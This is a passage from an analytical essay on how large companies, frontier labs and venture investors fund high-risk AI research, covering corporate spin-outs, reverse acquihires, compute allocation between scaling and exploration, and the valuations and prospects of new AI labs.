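Companies can also protect speculative work by putting it in a separate unit with its own managers, budget and reported results. Shareholders can then see how profitable the main business would be without it. Alphabet did this when it created Other Bets in 2015, and Meta began publishing separate results for Reality Labs in early 2022.

Publishing the losses separately also makes them easier to criticise. Gerstner could ask for a $5 billion limit on Reality Labs because Meta had told shareholders how much it was losing. Alphabet reveals less because it combines several businesses that are "not individually material" into one figure. A combined loss of $2.05 billion doesn't show how much came from Waymo and how much from a smaller project that is about to close. A failure within a group of bets therefore draws less criticism than the failure of a single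 bet with its own line in the accounts.

The next step is to let outsiders fund part of the unit. Isomorphic Labs, which uses AI to discover drugs, began in 2021 as a spin-out from DeepMind and raised $600 million in 2025 in a round led by the venture firm Thrive Capital. Waymo has also sold shares to outside investors, and it borrowed $5 billion in October 2026. In late 2025 Alphabet was pushing its ventures other than Waymo to become independent start-ups, according to a news report reprinted in Infinity Compliance's *Google Cloud, Gemini power Alphabet earnings as ‘AI now driving real business’*.

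Outside investors share the losses and set a value for the unit, which helps managers defend it. They also impose some of the discipline of staged financing, because the unit has to persuade people outside the parent company. Employees can own shares whose value depends on the unit's success, much as Holmström recommended for research groups.

In exchange, the parent gives up part of any later gain. The investors who supplied Waymo's $16 billion in February received about 13% of the company. The parent must also consider their interests before redirecting the work or using the results elsewhere. As long as the parent controls the unit, it still reports the unit's losses in its own accounts. Alphabet's reported loss on Other Bets grew even as Waymo raised outside money.

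### Buying into research that others run

A large company can also fund research that it does not manage. The simplest way is corporate venture capital, in which an operating company buys a minority stake in a start-up. Alphabet has invested in Discovery Loop and Google in Mirendil, both AI start-ups. Nvidia, which makes most of the chips used to train AI models, has stakes in many labs, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Mistral, Reflection AI, Thinking Machines Lab and Safe Superintelligence.

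A company that holds many such stakes has something close to a venture portfolio, and it can let most of them fail without dismissing anyone. This is the clearest case of large companies doing what supporters of venture funding say they can't, though other people choose and run the projects. Nvidia can also profit from a lab that eventually fails, because the labs spend much of their money on its chips. Microsoft similarly earns revenue from OpenAI even though OpenAI loses money.

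A company that buys a minority stake in an outside lab instead of doing the research itself gives up most of the gain. Suppose an in-house project costs $200 million and has a 5% chance of producing something worth $8 billion, for an average return of 2x. If the company instead spends $200 million on 10% of a lab with the same chance of success, the lab would have to become worth $80 billion for the stake to be worth $8 billion. If success made the lab worth only $8 billion, the stake would be worth $800 million, and the average return would be 0.2x. The high price partly pays for founders who would not have worked for a salary. A minority shareholder also has no automatic right to use the lab's technology and learns little from its failed experiments, whereas a company with its own laboratory can use the technology and learn from the failures.

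Buying the whole start-up solves some of these problems. SAP, the German business-software company, acquired Prior Labs, a Freiburg start-up that builds AI models for data in tables, the form in which most companies keep their records. Venture investors had taken the early risk by funding the start-up with a €9 million round in early 2025, so SAP could wait until the method had shown good results before acquiring the technology and the team. SAP now keeps all of any future gain and can connect the models directly to its products.

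If a buyer waits until a method works, the seller also knows that it works. The buyer then pays for the success and indirectly for some of the failures in the sellers' portfolios, since investors who expect most start-ups to fail will back them only if the successes sell for a lot. The research may also become less novel after the purchase, as it did in the mergers between different lines of business that Seru studied. SAP and Prior Labs both work on business data, so Seru's results give less reason to worry about their deal.

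In a reverse acquihire, a large company hires a start-up's leaders and licenses its technology without buying the company. Microsoft did this with Inflection AI in March 2024, hiring two co-founders and most of the staff and paying a reported $650 million, mostly for the licence. That August, Google made a similar deal with Character.AI, a chatbot company. Its founders, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, had left Google in 2021 after it refused to release a chatbot they had built. Both returned to Google, which reportedly paid about $2.7 billion, roughly 14 times what venture investors had put into the start-up.

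That deal shows roughly how much caution can cost. Google had employed the two researchers and owned their chatbot, but avoided the risk of releasing it. It then paid far more to get them back than it would have spent keeping them on the project. The comparison depends on hindsight, since many other people left Google with ideas that came to nothing, and it never had to pay for those failures.

These deals are quick and usually attract less attention from competition regulators than a full purchase, though Britain's regulator decided that the Inflection deal counted as a merger before clearing it. The buyer does not own the start-up or, in many cases, an exclusive right to its technology, so a competitor may be able to license the same technology. The deals also leave some employees behind. In July 2025, Google hired the chief executive and some of the researchers of the coding start-up Windsurf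 in a deal worth about $2.4 billion. A few days later, another AI company, Cognition, bought what remained, including the product and most of the staff.

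## How frontier AI labs divide effort between scaling and untried ideas

Minority stakes and reverse acquihires let a large company leave the riskiest research to others. How much it misses by doing so depends on whether frontier AI research consists of high-variance bets (premise 5). Much of the work inside frontier labs is scaling, or training a familiar kind of model with more compute and data.

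### Why scaling is easier to fund

Researchers can estimate what scaling will achieve before they pay for it. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues, most of them at OpenAI, trained language models of many sizes and measured the loss, a score for how badly a model predicts the next piece of text. For models of a suitable size, they found that

L ∝ C^(−0.05)

where L is the loss and C is the compute used in training. Ten times as much compute multiplies the loss by 10^(−0.05), or 0.89, an improvement of about 11%. A lab could therefore fit the curve to cheap models and predict the loss of an expensive one. This work helped guide the development of GPT-3 and GPT-4, according to Contrary Research. Some risk remains, because the loss doesn't reveal which new tasks a model will manage or what customers will pay for it.

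An untried design has no scaling curve from which to predict its performance. In a November 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Ilya Sutskever said that companies liked scaling because it was a low-risk way to use their resources. He said that more compute and data reliably gave them a better model, while researchers looking for something new might find nothing.

The choice is also a budgeting problem, because compute is scarce. Labs reserve chips long in advance, so a researcher who wants a thousand of them this month usually has to take them from another team, the next model or paying customers. OpenAI had the equivalent of about 1.7 million Nvidia H100 chips at the end of 2025, more than four times as many as a year earlier, according to *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) by the research group Epoch AI. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, still expects a shortage.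 Big Technology's *Greg Brockman On OpenAI’s Plan To Win* reports his view that the lab with the most compute will win if the leading labs keep improving at a similar pace. Managers who agree will hesitate to use chips on a long shot while competitors train larger models.

### Experiments and final training runs

A lab runs a long series of experiments before the final training run, which produces the model it releases. Epoch AI estimated that the final runs of released models accounted for about $480 million, or 9.6%, of an estimated $5 billion of compute that OpenAI used for research and training in 2024. It estimated the cost of the final runs from chip numbers, running times and rental prices. The total was based on figures that OpenAI had shown investors, which listed $3 billion for training compute and a $1 billion charge for research compute, whose cost OpenAI was spreading over several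 years. Epoch AI assumed two years, which put the research compute used in 2024 at $2 billion. If OpenAI had been spreading the cost over four years, the total would have been $7 billion and the share for final runs about 7%.

In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) compared OpenAI with two smaller Chinese companies that disclosed their spending when they listed in Hong Kong.

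| Company | Period | Research and development compute | Share spent on final runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |

The rest paid for experiments, synthetic training data, basic research and models that the companies never released. These are shares of spending, and final training runs probably account for a larger share of the computation because chips sit idle more often during experiments.

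Newer figures show how labs divide compute between research and serving customers, but not how they divide research between scaling and untried ideas. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI split its compute about evenly between research and customers in 2025. Downing (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, reports that Anthropic spent $8.9 billion on compute in the first half of 2026, most of it on research and development and less than a third on serving customers.

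If about 90% of research compute goes to something other than final runs, frontier labs may look very exploratory. But many experiments test small changes to a method that already works. Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, has explained that a lab wants to be sure of its method before it pays for a large run, according to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*

Suppose a lab tests 200 small changes to its training method, each with a 10% chance of making training 1% more efficient. Most of the tests will fail, as most venture investments do, but about 20 should succeed and together improve efficiency by about 22%. The chance of fewer than ten successes is less than 1%. The total gain is predictable, even though each test's result is not, because no single success matters much. The 90% includes both tests like these and high-variance bets, and the published figures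 don't separate them.

### How projects compete for chips

In Core Memory's *How OpenAI Shapes Its Research And What's Next* (2025), OpenAI's chief research officer, Mark Chen, said that he and the chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, rank about 300 projects in a spreadsheet every one to two months to decide how to allocate compute. He said researchers try to make "backroom deals" for extra chips, and that saying no is the hardest part. He also said that OpenAI spends more compute on exploration than on training finished models, which agrees with Epoch AI's estimate.

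That portfolio is about ten times as large as a typical venture fund's, but the same two people judge every project, so an idea they both underrate cannot get support elsewhere in the company. In Latent Space's *OpenAI’s Research Playbook* (2026), Chen said that managers also receive flexible pools of compute for projects they believe in, which reduces this problem a little. A researcher can then proceed with one manager's support, much as a start-up can with one champion at a venture firm. In the same interview, however, he described a move towards more central direction, with three to five main bets for each research group.

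Other employees gave a less favourable account in the Irish Times' *OpenAI’s ChatGPT push triggers senior staff exits* (2026), a Financial Times report based on interviews with ten current and former staff. Several people close to the company said that researchers who did not work on language models were often denied compute or given too little to test their ideas. Teams working on images and video felt neglected, and OpenAI later cut Sora, its video product. Chen rejected this, saying that long-term research still received most of the company's compute and included hundreds of projects that researchers started themselves. Both accounts could be accurate if most of that long-term research concerns language models.

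In July 2023 OpenAI publicly promised 20% of the compute it had secured by then to a new team, led by Sutskever and Jan Leike, to study how to control AI systems more capable than people. Fortune (2024) reports that the team never received close to that amount, and that managers routinely rejected its requests for extra chips between quarterly budget meetings.

### OpenAI's early projects

OpenAI once spread its effort much more widely. In 2016 it released Gym and Universe, software for training AI agents on games and other tasks. In 2019 its researchers built a system that beat the world champions at the video game Dota 2, and trained a robot hand to solve a Rubik's Cube. Another group, working on language, found in 2017 that a model trained only to predict the next character of Amazon reviews had also learned to tell favourable reviews from unfavourable ones.

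The first GPT model followed in 2018, using the transformer that Google researchers had published a year earlier. OpenAI trained it on eight chips for a month. It had 117 million parameters, the numbers a model adjusts during training. GPT-2 had 1.5 billion in 2019, and GPT-3 had 175 billion in 2020. OpenAI closed its robotics team soon afterwards and concentrated on language models.

OpenAI had to concentrate its resources on GPT-3, which needed far more compute than the company could have given to each of ten equal projects. Its earlier, more varied research also mattered. OpenAI's researchers developed a training method called proximal policy optimisation for simulated robots and games, and later used it to teach language models to follow instructions, a step towards ChatGPT. On the podcast Cheeky Pint, Brockman said that progress is fundamentally about compute, combined with an algorithm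 that can absorb it. If he is right, exploration was useful because it found such an algorithm, and further exploration became less attractive once OpenAI had one.

OpenAI narrowed its focus gradually, trying several ideas while each was cheap, then putting more into language models as each larger one worked. This resembles staged financing, but venture investors had little to do with the early part. Donors funded OpenAI as a non-profit until 2019. Greg Brockman recalls in Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment* that Sam Altman, now chief executive, had proposed the non-profit structure. Microsoft, a listed company, then invested $1 billion as OpenAI turned to scaling.

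One success can't show which strategy works better on average, because labs that concentrated on the wrong idea are easily forgotten. Google is a partial comparison, since it had more researchers and projects and had invented the transformer, but was slower to concentrate on large language models as a product.

### What researchers who left have said

Several well-known researchers have left large labs to start their own. Jerry Tworek made the clearest complaint when he left OpenAI in January 2026, saying that the work he had in mind was difficult to pursue there, the Irish Times reports. He was interested in continual learning, in which a model keeps learning from new data after its initial training. People close to him said OpenAI's leaders refused his requests for more staff and compute. Others familiar with the dispute said Pachocki disagreed with his scientific approach and thought existing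 language models more promising. The refusal may have reflected caution or a reasonable judgement that the idea was worse. Tworek also praised Anthropic's focus, according to The Decoder, so he does not object to every lab that concentrates its effort.

When Leike resigned from OpenAI in 2024, he wrote that his team had sometimes struggled to get compute. Sutskever, who left at the same time, announced Safe Superintelligence as a company with a single goal, free from product cycles and short-term commercial pressure. Neither complaint quite supports premise 5, because Leike's was about safety research and Sutskever wanted to escape commercial distraction rather than run a large portfolio of long shots.

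Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, clashed with the company's leadership over research direction, according to Axios' *Big-name AI founders could hit a wall*. He doubts that language models can lead to human-level intelligence and prefers models that learn how the physical world behaves. When he left, he said his start-up would continue research he had pursued for years with colleagues at Meta and elsewhere. Meta had paid for that work and released models based on it, and it planned to become a partner of the new company. The disagreement therefore seems to have been about how much priority the research deserved.

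David Silver, who led DeepMind's work on the Go-playing program AlphaGo, left to found Ineffable Intelligence, which aims to train agents through their own experience instead of human text. He had worked on that idea for much of his time at DeepMind, and argued for it in a 2025 essay with the computer scientist Richard Sutton before leaving.

Jeff Dean was Google's chief scientist before he and three others founded Discovery Loop in August 2026. In *Our Seed Round*, Dean (2026) credits the company's progress to a small team with plenty of compute and the freedom to build quickly. He mentions nothing that Google refused to let him do, and Alphabet is one of his investors.

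All these founders have a reason to present their former employers as limited, since they need to persuade investors and recruits that a new lab can do something a richer one can't. They also know more about how labs work than outsiders do. Chen has the opposite interest, because he needs to keep his researchers. The ten current and former employees who spoke to the Financial Times may have had less reason to promote one view, but they were anonymous, so their motives are harder to judge.

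Explaining Sequoia's investment in Flapping Airplanes, Cahn argues that an approach centred on compute heavily favours projects that produce results within one or two years, while one centred on research would include projects lasting five to ten years and many bets that are each unlikely to work. He also worries that drawing researchers out of universities and into scaling could delay human-level AI. GV, which invested in the same lab, accuses the large labs of "scale orthodoxy" in *Better Wings*. Both firms profit if Flapping Airplanes succeeds, but GV notes that some of the lab's backers also own stakes in the established labs, so they have less reason to exaggerate those labs' failings than investors who backed only newcomers.

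Cahn's longer horizon sits awkwardly with venture funding, because a ten-year project would last as long as a typical fund.

Former insiders disagree about whether more breakthroughs are needed. Bob McGrew, who once led research at OpenAI, argued in an interview published as Sequoia Capital's *The Breakthroughs Needed for AGI Have Already Been Made* that the main ideas for artificial general intelligence already exist. If he is right, a lab can sensibly keep scaling up known methods and loses little by ignoring untried ideas.

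### New methods from large labs

Large labs have produced some of the most important new methods. Eight researchers, most of them at Google, introduced the transformer in 2017 while trying to improve machine translation. Google DeepMind has since shown a diffusion language model, which refines a whole block of text at once instead of writing one piece at a time. It has also shown Genie, a model that generates interactive worlds. Both are among the fields where Radical Ventures says neolabs are betting against the established approach.

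OpenAI already had a popular product when it developed reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering. Chen called this "a very unpopular bet at the time". Colleagues asked why they should try something else when the existing training methods were working so well. He credited Pachocki and Sutskever with the conviction to start, and said it still took a lot of steering to get the whole company behind the idea. Tworek helped build the resulting model, o1, which OpenAI released in 2024. He says such research is no longer possible at the company.

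Reasoning models are strong evidence that commercial pressure doesn't stop a lab from making a high-variance bet. They are weaker evidence against Cahn, because they succeeded after a year or two and built on language models the company already had. The transformer also produced results quickly. DeepMind's protein-folding work took about four years to reach its main success, which is closer to the timescale Cahn has in mind, but DeepMind did much of it before Alphabet asked the lab to build commercial models.

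Chen thinks people probably don't have many big new bets left to make, because AI models will soon produce more of the ideas themselves. This gives him a reason to concentrate on a few bets now.

### What one experiment costs

Whether a lab can afford many untried ideas depends largely on the cost of testing one. Google's researchers trained the largest of the original transformer models on eight chips in three and a half days, or 672 chip-hours, which would cost about $1,300 at $2 an hour. The month of training for the first GPT model would cost about $12,000 at the same price. For GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in 2025, the midpoints of Epoch AI's ranges imply about 63,000 faster chips running for four months, at a cost of roughly $390 million.

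Sutskever uses the transformer to argue that a lab can discover something important without having the most compute in the world. But an idea that works on a small model may fail on a large one, so the lab has to pay for bigger tests even if it never trains a model the size of GPT-4.5.

Suppose a lab has $1 billion for untried ideas, and each has an independent 2% chance of becoming a major advance.

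| Cost of testing one idea | Ideas the lab can test | Chance of at least one major advance |
|---|---|---|
| $10 million | 100 | 87% |
| $50 million | 20 | 33% |
| $100 million | 10 | 18% |
| $500 million | 2 | 4% |

A lab with $1 billion for untried ideas could run 100 tests at $10 million each, spreading its risk as a venture fund does with a large portfolio. At $500 million each, it could run only two, and a cautious manager would reasonably spend the money on scaling instead. Epoch AI makes a similar point about large labs. When training runs are many times bigger, a failed experiment costs many times more, so the richest labs may keep to proven methods while poorer ones try unusual ideas to save compute. But the poorer labs also struggle to pay for the tests that would show whether those ideas work at scale.

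Large labs can afford to try more ideas than these prices suggest, because their budgets are so big. OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, according to Epoch AI. If half of that went to research, as in 2025, 1% of the research share would be $250 million. That is more than Flapping Airplanes raised in its first round, though OpenAI's managers would still have to choose not to spend it on the next language model.

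Labs also gain less from exploring when competitors can copy their discoveries. Denain and Wu write that a competitor who learns which ideas work can skip most of the experiments and pay for little more than the final training run. They cite Anthropic's finding that MiniMax had collected more than 13 million exchanges with Claude to train its own models. The problem may be worse for investors in a neolab, because a larger lab could copy its published discoveries and scale them faster.

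AI agents may now be making experiments cheaper. The neolab Mirendil says that one researcher, working with agents, pretrained a coding model from scratch in three and a half months, using less than $10 million of compute. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from a huge body of data. AiSeek's *Mirendil Raises $1B in Series A* (2026) notes that the company called the model competitive but gave no performance figures with that claim. The cost covers only pretraining compute, not the researcher's pay or the later training that turned the model into a finished system. Mirendil also has a commercial reason to advertise the result, because it is developing a product that uses hundreds of agents to write code and run experiments.

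The figures, if they are right, show that one person can do work that used to need a team. But pretraining a coding model is a known task, so they do not show that untried ideas have become cheap to test. Agents mostly save researchers' time, so their effect depends on how much of an experiment's cost is staff. Suppose a test needs $1 million of staff time and $9 million of compute. Agents that cut the staff cost by 90% would reduce the total from $10 million to $9.1 million. If the same test needed only $100,000 of compute, the total would fall from $1.1 million to $200,000, and the lab could run more than five tests for the original cost of one.

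AI agents will probably make small experiments much more plentiful before they make large ones affordable. Dean reports that Discovery Loop, with 43 staff, has already run more than 5,000 automated improvement loops, in which agents try to improve its models and infrastructure. Many of those loops probably resemble the small tests that established labs run by the thousand, so the count is a poor measure of how many separate high-risk ideas the company has tried. If agents also produce more ideas that seem to work on small models, competition for the chips to test them at scale could increase.

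New labs won't be the only ones with these tools. Kleiner Perkins, an investor in Mirendil, writes that one of Mirendil's founders had started and led Anthropic's effort to automate AI research. Anthropic has continued that work. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the company's stock-market filing to mean that AI that improves AI is the core of its business plan, and that Anthropic warns it would lose to its rivals without it.

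## Venture money in new AI research labs since 2024

Since 2024, venture investors have put billions of dollars into neolabs that expect to do years of research before they sell much. These investments are the closest thing to a direct test of premises 1 and 2 in AI research. Many of the labs are less than two years old, so it is too early to judge their returns. But the prices, investors and terms of the deals already show how closely they resemble an ordinary venture portfolio.

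### Counting the labs

Estimates of how many new AI research labs there are and how much they have raised vary widely. Radical Ventures counts more than 40 neolabs that have raised $40 billion, while a Leonis Capital report published by Sina Tech gives figures of 119 labs and $94.3 billion. *A San Francisco AI lab with a couple dozen staff* (Rojas, 2026) gives a narrower figure of 29 labs founded since June 2024, with $23 billion from venture investors.

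The gap probably comes mainly from how each firm defines a neolab. Leonis includes Chinese companies, humanoid robot makers, and Mistral, a French lab with annual revenue of about $400 million. Radical Ventures uses a narrower definition and attributes only $15 billion to neolabs pursuing general intelligence rather than one specialty.

Joshi and colleagues at the venture firm NEA measured the combined valuation of private AI labs, not the money they raised, and put it at $1.68 trillion in June 2026. Labs they call frontier generalists accounted for 93.6% of that, almost all of it in OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Safe Superintelligence. Safe Superintelligence's $32 billion is about 2% of the total, so the figure mostly describes established labs.

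All three firms are venture investors and gain when neolabs attract money. Radical Ventures co-led Discovery Loop's first round, NEA has backed World Labs and Sakana AI, and both firms end their articles by inviting neolab founders to contact them. NEA also uses its concentration figure to argue that the next big returns will come from specialised labs, the kind it funds.

### Three labs when they raised their money

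Safe Superintelligence raised $1 billion within four months of its launch in June 2024. FutureSearch's *Which AI Researchers Have the Most Valuable Skills?* puts its valuation after that round at $5 billion. Less than a year later, its valuation had reached $32 billion, though the lab had still not published a plan. Seetharaman (2026) reported in *Nvidia to invest $5 billion in Ilya Sutskever’s AI startup, source says* that Nvidia agreed in July 2026 to buy another $5 billion of shares. Dina (2026) reported in *Nvidia invests in Sutskever's SSI to 10x its compute* that the lab expects the deal to give it ten times as much compute within 12 months. The lab has about 50 staff and has not released a product or any research.

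Discovery Loop closed its first round in December 2026, about three months after it launched. Dean writes that more than 200 individuals invested alongside the venture firms, including the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun. By then the lab had built its own software for running experiments and begun sharing early results with a few companies. Dean does not give a valuation, but Sina Tech had reported that the lab was seeking about $10 billion.

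Mirendil launched in June 2026 with $200 million, at a valuation of around $1 billion. Five months later it raised another $1 billion (Rojas, 2026, *Mirendil raises $1 billion Series A five months after launch*). The lab had a platform on which AI agents do research and a coding model that one researcher had trained using the platform. It has not disclosed any revenue.

| Lab | Latest round | Valuation | Investors in that round |
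|---|---|---|---|
| Safe Superintelligence | $5 billion, July 2026 | $32 billion before this round | Nvidia |
| Discovery Loop | $1.2 billion, December 2026 | Undisclosed (about $10 billion sought) | Radical Ventures and Khosla Ventures (leaders), Lightspeed, Kleiner Perkins, Doerr Capital, Alphabet |
| Mirendil | $1 billion, November 2026 | Undisclosed ($5 billion in reported talks) | Kleiner Perkins and Clearlake Capital (leaders), Battery Ventures, Google and others |

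### Whether the bets are small and numerous

A billion-dollar round can be a small bet for each investor if enough of them share it. In *The Virgin Unicorns*, published by GeekWire, the AI researcher Oren Etzioni studied 12 labs with valuations above $1 billion and no product on general sale. He writes that each of their rounds had between ten and twenty investors. If 15 investors split $1 billion equally, each pays about $67 million, and a $2 billion fund could make 30 such bets.

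The lead investor in a round usually pays much more than an equal share. Dealroom's *The 2026 Deep Tech Report* (2026), which covers start-ups built on new science or engineering, puts the lead investor's median share of an American Series A round at 46%. At that rate, leading a $1 billion round would cost $460 million, and leading 30 would cost almost $14 billion. Lead investors in very large rounds probably take a smaller share than the median, since the typical Series A in Dealroom's data is $12 million. Even so, few venture firms could build a broad portfolio this way.

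There may also be too few labs for a fund to count on a 100x winner. Even a fund that owned part of all 119 labs in Leonis's count would have a 27% chance of holding one, at the power-law odds used earlier. Those odds come from much cheaper investments, so the real chance is probably lower.

Leonis sorted its 119 labs by how much it costs to test their main idea and how quickly a success would bring in sales.

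| Cost of testing the idea | Speed of sales after success | Labs | Share of money raised | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | Slow | 60 | 60% | Superintelligence, general-purpose robots, drug discovery |
| High | Fast | 24 | 30% | Frontier models, defence systems |
| Low | Fast | 26 | 8% | Small models, image and video generation |
| Low | Slow | 9 | 2% | Probabilistic methods, safety research |

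Leonis considers only labs with cheap tests and fast sales a natural fit for venture funds, and these labs have received 8% of the money. It compares labs with expensive tests and slow sales to the Manhattan Project and the Apollo programme, which governments paid for because they wanted the capability.

Much of the money in the largest rounds comes from outside venture capital. Etzioni lists Jeff Bezos, the bank JPMorgan and the asset manager BlackRock among the main backers of Project Prometheus, Bezos's AI lab. Nvidia supplied $5 billion to Safe Superintelligence, more than 60% of everything the lab has raised. Britain's Sovereign AI fund, a public body, owns part of Ineffable Intelligence, which has no product. The recent funding of new AI labs is therefore weak evidence that only venture funds will back such research, because Nvidia, a listed company, has supplied most of the money for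 Safe Superintelligence, the best-known of these labs.

### Labs that could fail together

Neolabs depend on many of the same people and companies. Nvidia has invested in 34 of the 119 labs in Leonis's data, more than any venture firm, and in nine of Etzioni's 12. It also backs much smaller labs such as Noeri, which raised $110 million in November 2026 from Nvidia, NEA and others (Dina, 2026, *Noeri raises $110m from Menlo and Nvidia for self-improving AI*). Google has invested in Mirendil and rents computing power to it. If Nvidia or the large cloud companies cut back, many labs would lose an investor and find chips harder to get at the same time.

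The founders also have similar backgrounds, so they may share blind spots as well as skills. According to Radical Ventures, more than 40 neolab founders came from Google DeepMind, more than from the other three frontier labs combined.

Competition from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google is probably the most important risk that the new labs share. Radical Ventures lists it among the main dangers, citing Magic and Poolside, two coding start-ups that OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code overtook. If a fund owns part of 20 labs, each with an independent 5% chance of a large success, it has a 64% chance of at least one success. If there is instead a 50% chance that the frontier labs stay so far ahead that every new lab fails, and otherwise each has an independent 10% chance, each lab still has a 5% chance overall, but the fund's chance of at least one success falls to 44%.

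The labs' technical ideas vary more than their backers do. Some labs are building models of the physical world, while others want AI to learn from its own experience, keep learning after training, or write whole blocks of text at once. One of these ideas could fail without affecting the rest. But nearly all the labs depend on today's language models falling short in some way, so rapid progress with existing methods would hurt most of them.

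Sequoia and Andreessen Horowitz own stakes in established labs, and those stakes would lose value if a new approach overtook the labs. A stake in a neolab partly insures them against that loss, even if it would be a poor investment on its own. A fund that owns only neolabs has no stakes in established labs to offset its losses if the new approaches fail.

### What a high price requires

Investors who buy at a high valuation need an enormous success, and every later round makes the requirement larger. When a company sells new shares, existing investors own a smaller part of it, which is known as dilution. If a lab is worth E when an investor buys, and later rounds sell fractions d₁, d₂ and so on of the company, the value it must reach for a return multiple of M is

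V = E × M / [(1 − d₁)(1 − d₂)…]

Dealroom gives the median dilution in American deep-tech companies as 22% in the Series A round, 19% in Series B, 16% in Series C and 11% in later rounds. An investor who buys in the seed round and invests no more keeps about 47% of the original stake after four more rounds (0.78 × 0.81 × 0.84 × 0.89). A lab valued at $10 billion in its seed round must therefore reach about $1.06 trillion to return 50x to that investor, compared with $500 billion without dilution.

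| Valuation at the time of investment | Value needed for 10x | Value needed for 50x |
|---|---|---|
| $20 million (median deep-tech seed round) | $420 million | $2.1 billion |
| $1 billion | $21 billion | $106 billion |
| $10 billion | $212 billion | $1.06 trillion |
| $32 billion | $680 billion | $3.4 trillion |

Famous founders can sell smaller stakes in their companies. If a lab sold only 12% in each of the four later rounds, it would have to be worth about $830 billion for the investment made at a $10 billion valuation to return 50x. That is still about half of what all private AI labs together were worth in June 2026, by NEA's count.

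Leonis makes the same point with two labs that both end up worth $100 billion. Someone who invests now in a superintelligence lab that is valued at $32 billion and needs another $15 billion would make about 2.5 times their money. Someone who invests in a lab that is valued at $1 billion and needs $300 million would make about 87 times.

Etzioni applied this reasoning to his whole group. The 12 labs are worth about $127 billion together, and early-stage investors aim for ten times their money. If 11 labs return nothing, the last must be worth roughly $1.3 trillion to meet that target, and more after dilution. The group would break even, before dilution, if that lab reached $127 billion. OpenAI and Anthropic have both passed that figure, so the neolabs could well repay their investors but fall short of the tenfold return.

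IEEE ComSoc's *FT* (2025) quotes a venture investor who complained that the market was treating every AI start-up as an outlier. A power law with one huge winner can justify a high price for that winner, but not for all its competitors as well.

### Staging when founders keep control

Etzioni criticises investors for investing in one large round based on the founders' CVs. Many neolabs have raised several rounds, but these can come so quickly that outsiders learn little in between. Flapping Airplanes raised $1 billion in its second round, nine months after its first, and its valuation quadrupled to $6 billion. It had about two dozen staff and still no product. Investors may have seen private results that justified the increase, and Leonis notes that labs show them selected internal tests.

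Paying in stages saves money only if a bad result would have stopped the next payment. Leonis thinks that neolab valuations depend heavily on signals other than research results, such as a well-known researcher joining, a large order for chips, or the last rise in valuation. These signals mostly reflect what a lab has bought or attracted and don't show that its idea works.

Investors sometimes refuse to fund these labs. In late 2025 Thinking Machines Lab, founded by OpenAI's former chief technology officer Mira Murati, tried to raise money at a valuation of $50 billion, about four times the $12 billion of its last completed round. The new round failed, but the lab had already raised $2 billion and stayed open.

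Investors would find it hard to close Murati's lab. Future Nexus reports that her vote on the board equals all the other votes plus one, and the Financial Times writer Robin Wigglesworth described the investors as accepting "zero control". They can decline to invest again, but they cannot dismiss Murati or shut the lab to recover its unspent money.

This arrangement gives researchers the freedom described in premise 2, but it takes away investors' ability to stop funding failures, which is also part of premise 2. Even a board seat would be of limited help, because few investors can tell whether an unfinished idea is going well.

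A supplier may be better placed to judge a lab's research. According to Evertiq's *Nvidia to invest $5B in startup, accesses its ‘closely guarded research’* (2026), Nvidia's deal lets it see work that Safe Superintelligence keeps from the public. Nvidia also controls access to the chips the lab is counting on. It may therefore have more influence than venture firms that invested earlier, though it has a reason to keep a struggling customer in business.

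### Results so far

A few neolabs have released models, none of them close to the best. FutureSearch's *The Neolabs Are a Bet Against Superintelligence* reports that Thinking Machines' Inkling, a model with 975 billion parameters, entered the index run by the testing firm Artificial Analysis in thirteenth place out of about 100. Reflection AI's Beam 1.0, released in October 2026, scored 30 on the same index, when fifth place required 54.

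Some labs have found customers. Rojas reports that by September 2026 Thinking Machines was earning revenue at a rate of more than $100 million a year, partly from Tinker, a tool for adapting existing models. Only 16 of the 119 labs in Leonis's data disclose any revenue.

The clearest sale is SAP's purchase of Prior Labs in May 2026. Joshi and his colleagues write that SAP committed more than €1 billion to bring in the team. That sum may include money for future research, so it is not a reliable measure of what the investors earned. But even a modest part of it would have been a large return on the €9 million that Prior Labs raised in early 2025. Prior Labs built a specialised model cheaply, and Leonis thinks labs of that kind suit venture funds.

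Some founders have gone back to large companies. Daniel Gross, who co-founded Safe Superintelligence, left for Meta in 2025, and Barret Zoph, a co-founder of Thinking Machines, returned to OpenAI in January 2026. According to *AI Is Going Back to the Lab*, such departures have unsettled investors, and the largest companies offer some researchers more than $100 million. When investors have paid mainly for a team, losing one of its leaders can remove much of what they bought.

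It is too soon to expect many closures, since labs with several years of funding can keep working whether or not their ideas are good. An earlier group of companies gives some idea of what may follow. S&P Global (2026) compared the valuations of 14 leading generative-AI companies between February 2024 and February 2026 and concluded that nine had stalled and fallen behind others. Most of the nine had raised no more money or had changed strategy. S&P does not call them failures, but investors who paid a high price in 2024 needed them to keep growing.

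### Scenarios and forecasts

Radical Ventures, which invests in new AI research labs, describes three possible outcomes for such a lab. In the best, the lab follows Anthropic's path, raises tens of billions of dollars and becomes a frontier lab. In the middle one, which Radical calls its base case, a larger company absorbs the lab's staff and technology. In the worst, the money runs out before the lab has a business, its researchers leave, and its technology goes to waste. Radical gives no probabilities for these outcomes.

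Investors may not do well from a reverse acquihire, which Radical warns can limit or exclude payments to them. Leonis is more optimistic. It argues that a strong team keeps its value even if the company fails, which limits investors' losses and helps justify the prices of the cheaper labs. Leonis cites Character.AI, Inflection and a similar start-up, Adept. Google paid far more for Character.AI than investors had put in, but Inflection had raised $1.5 billion, more than twice what Microsoft reportedly paid.

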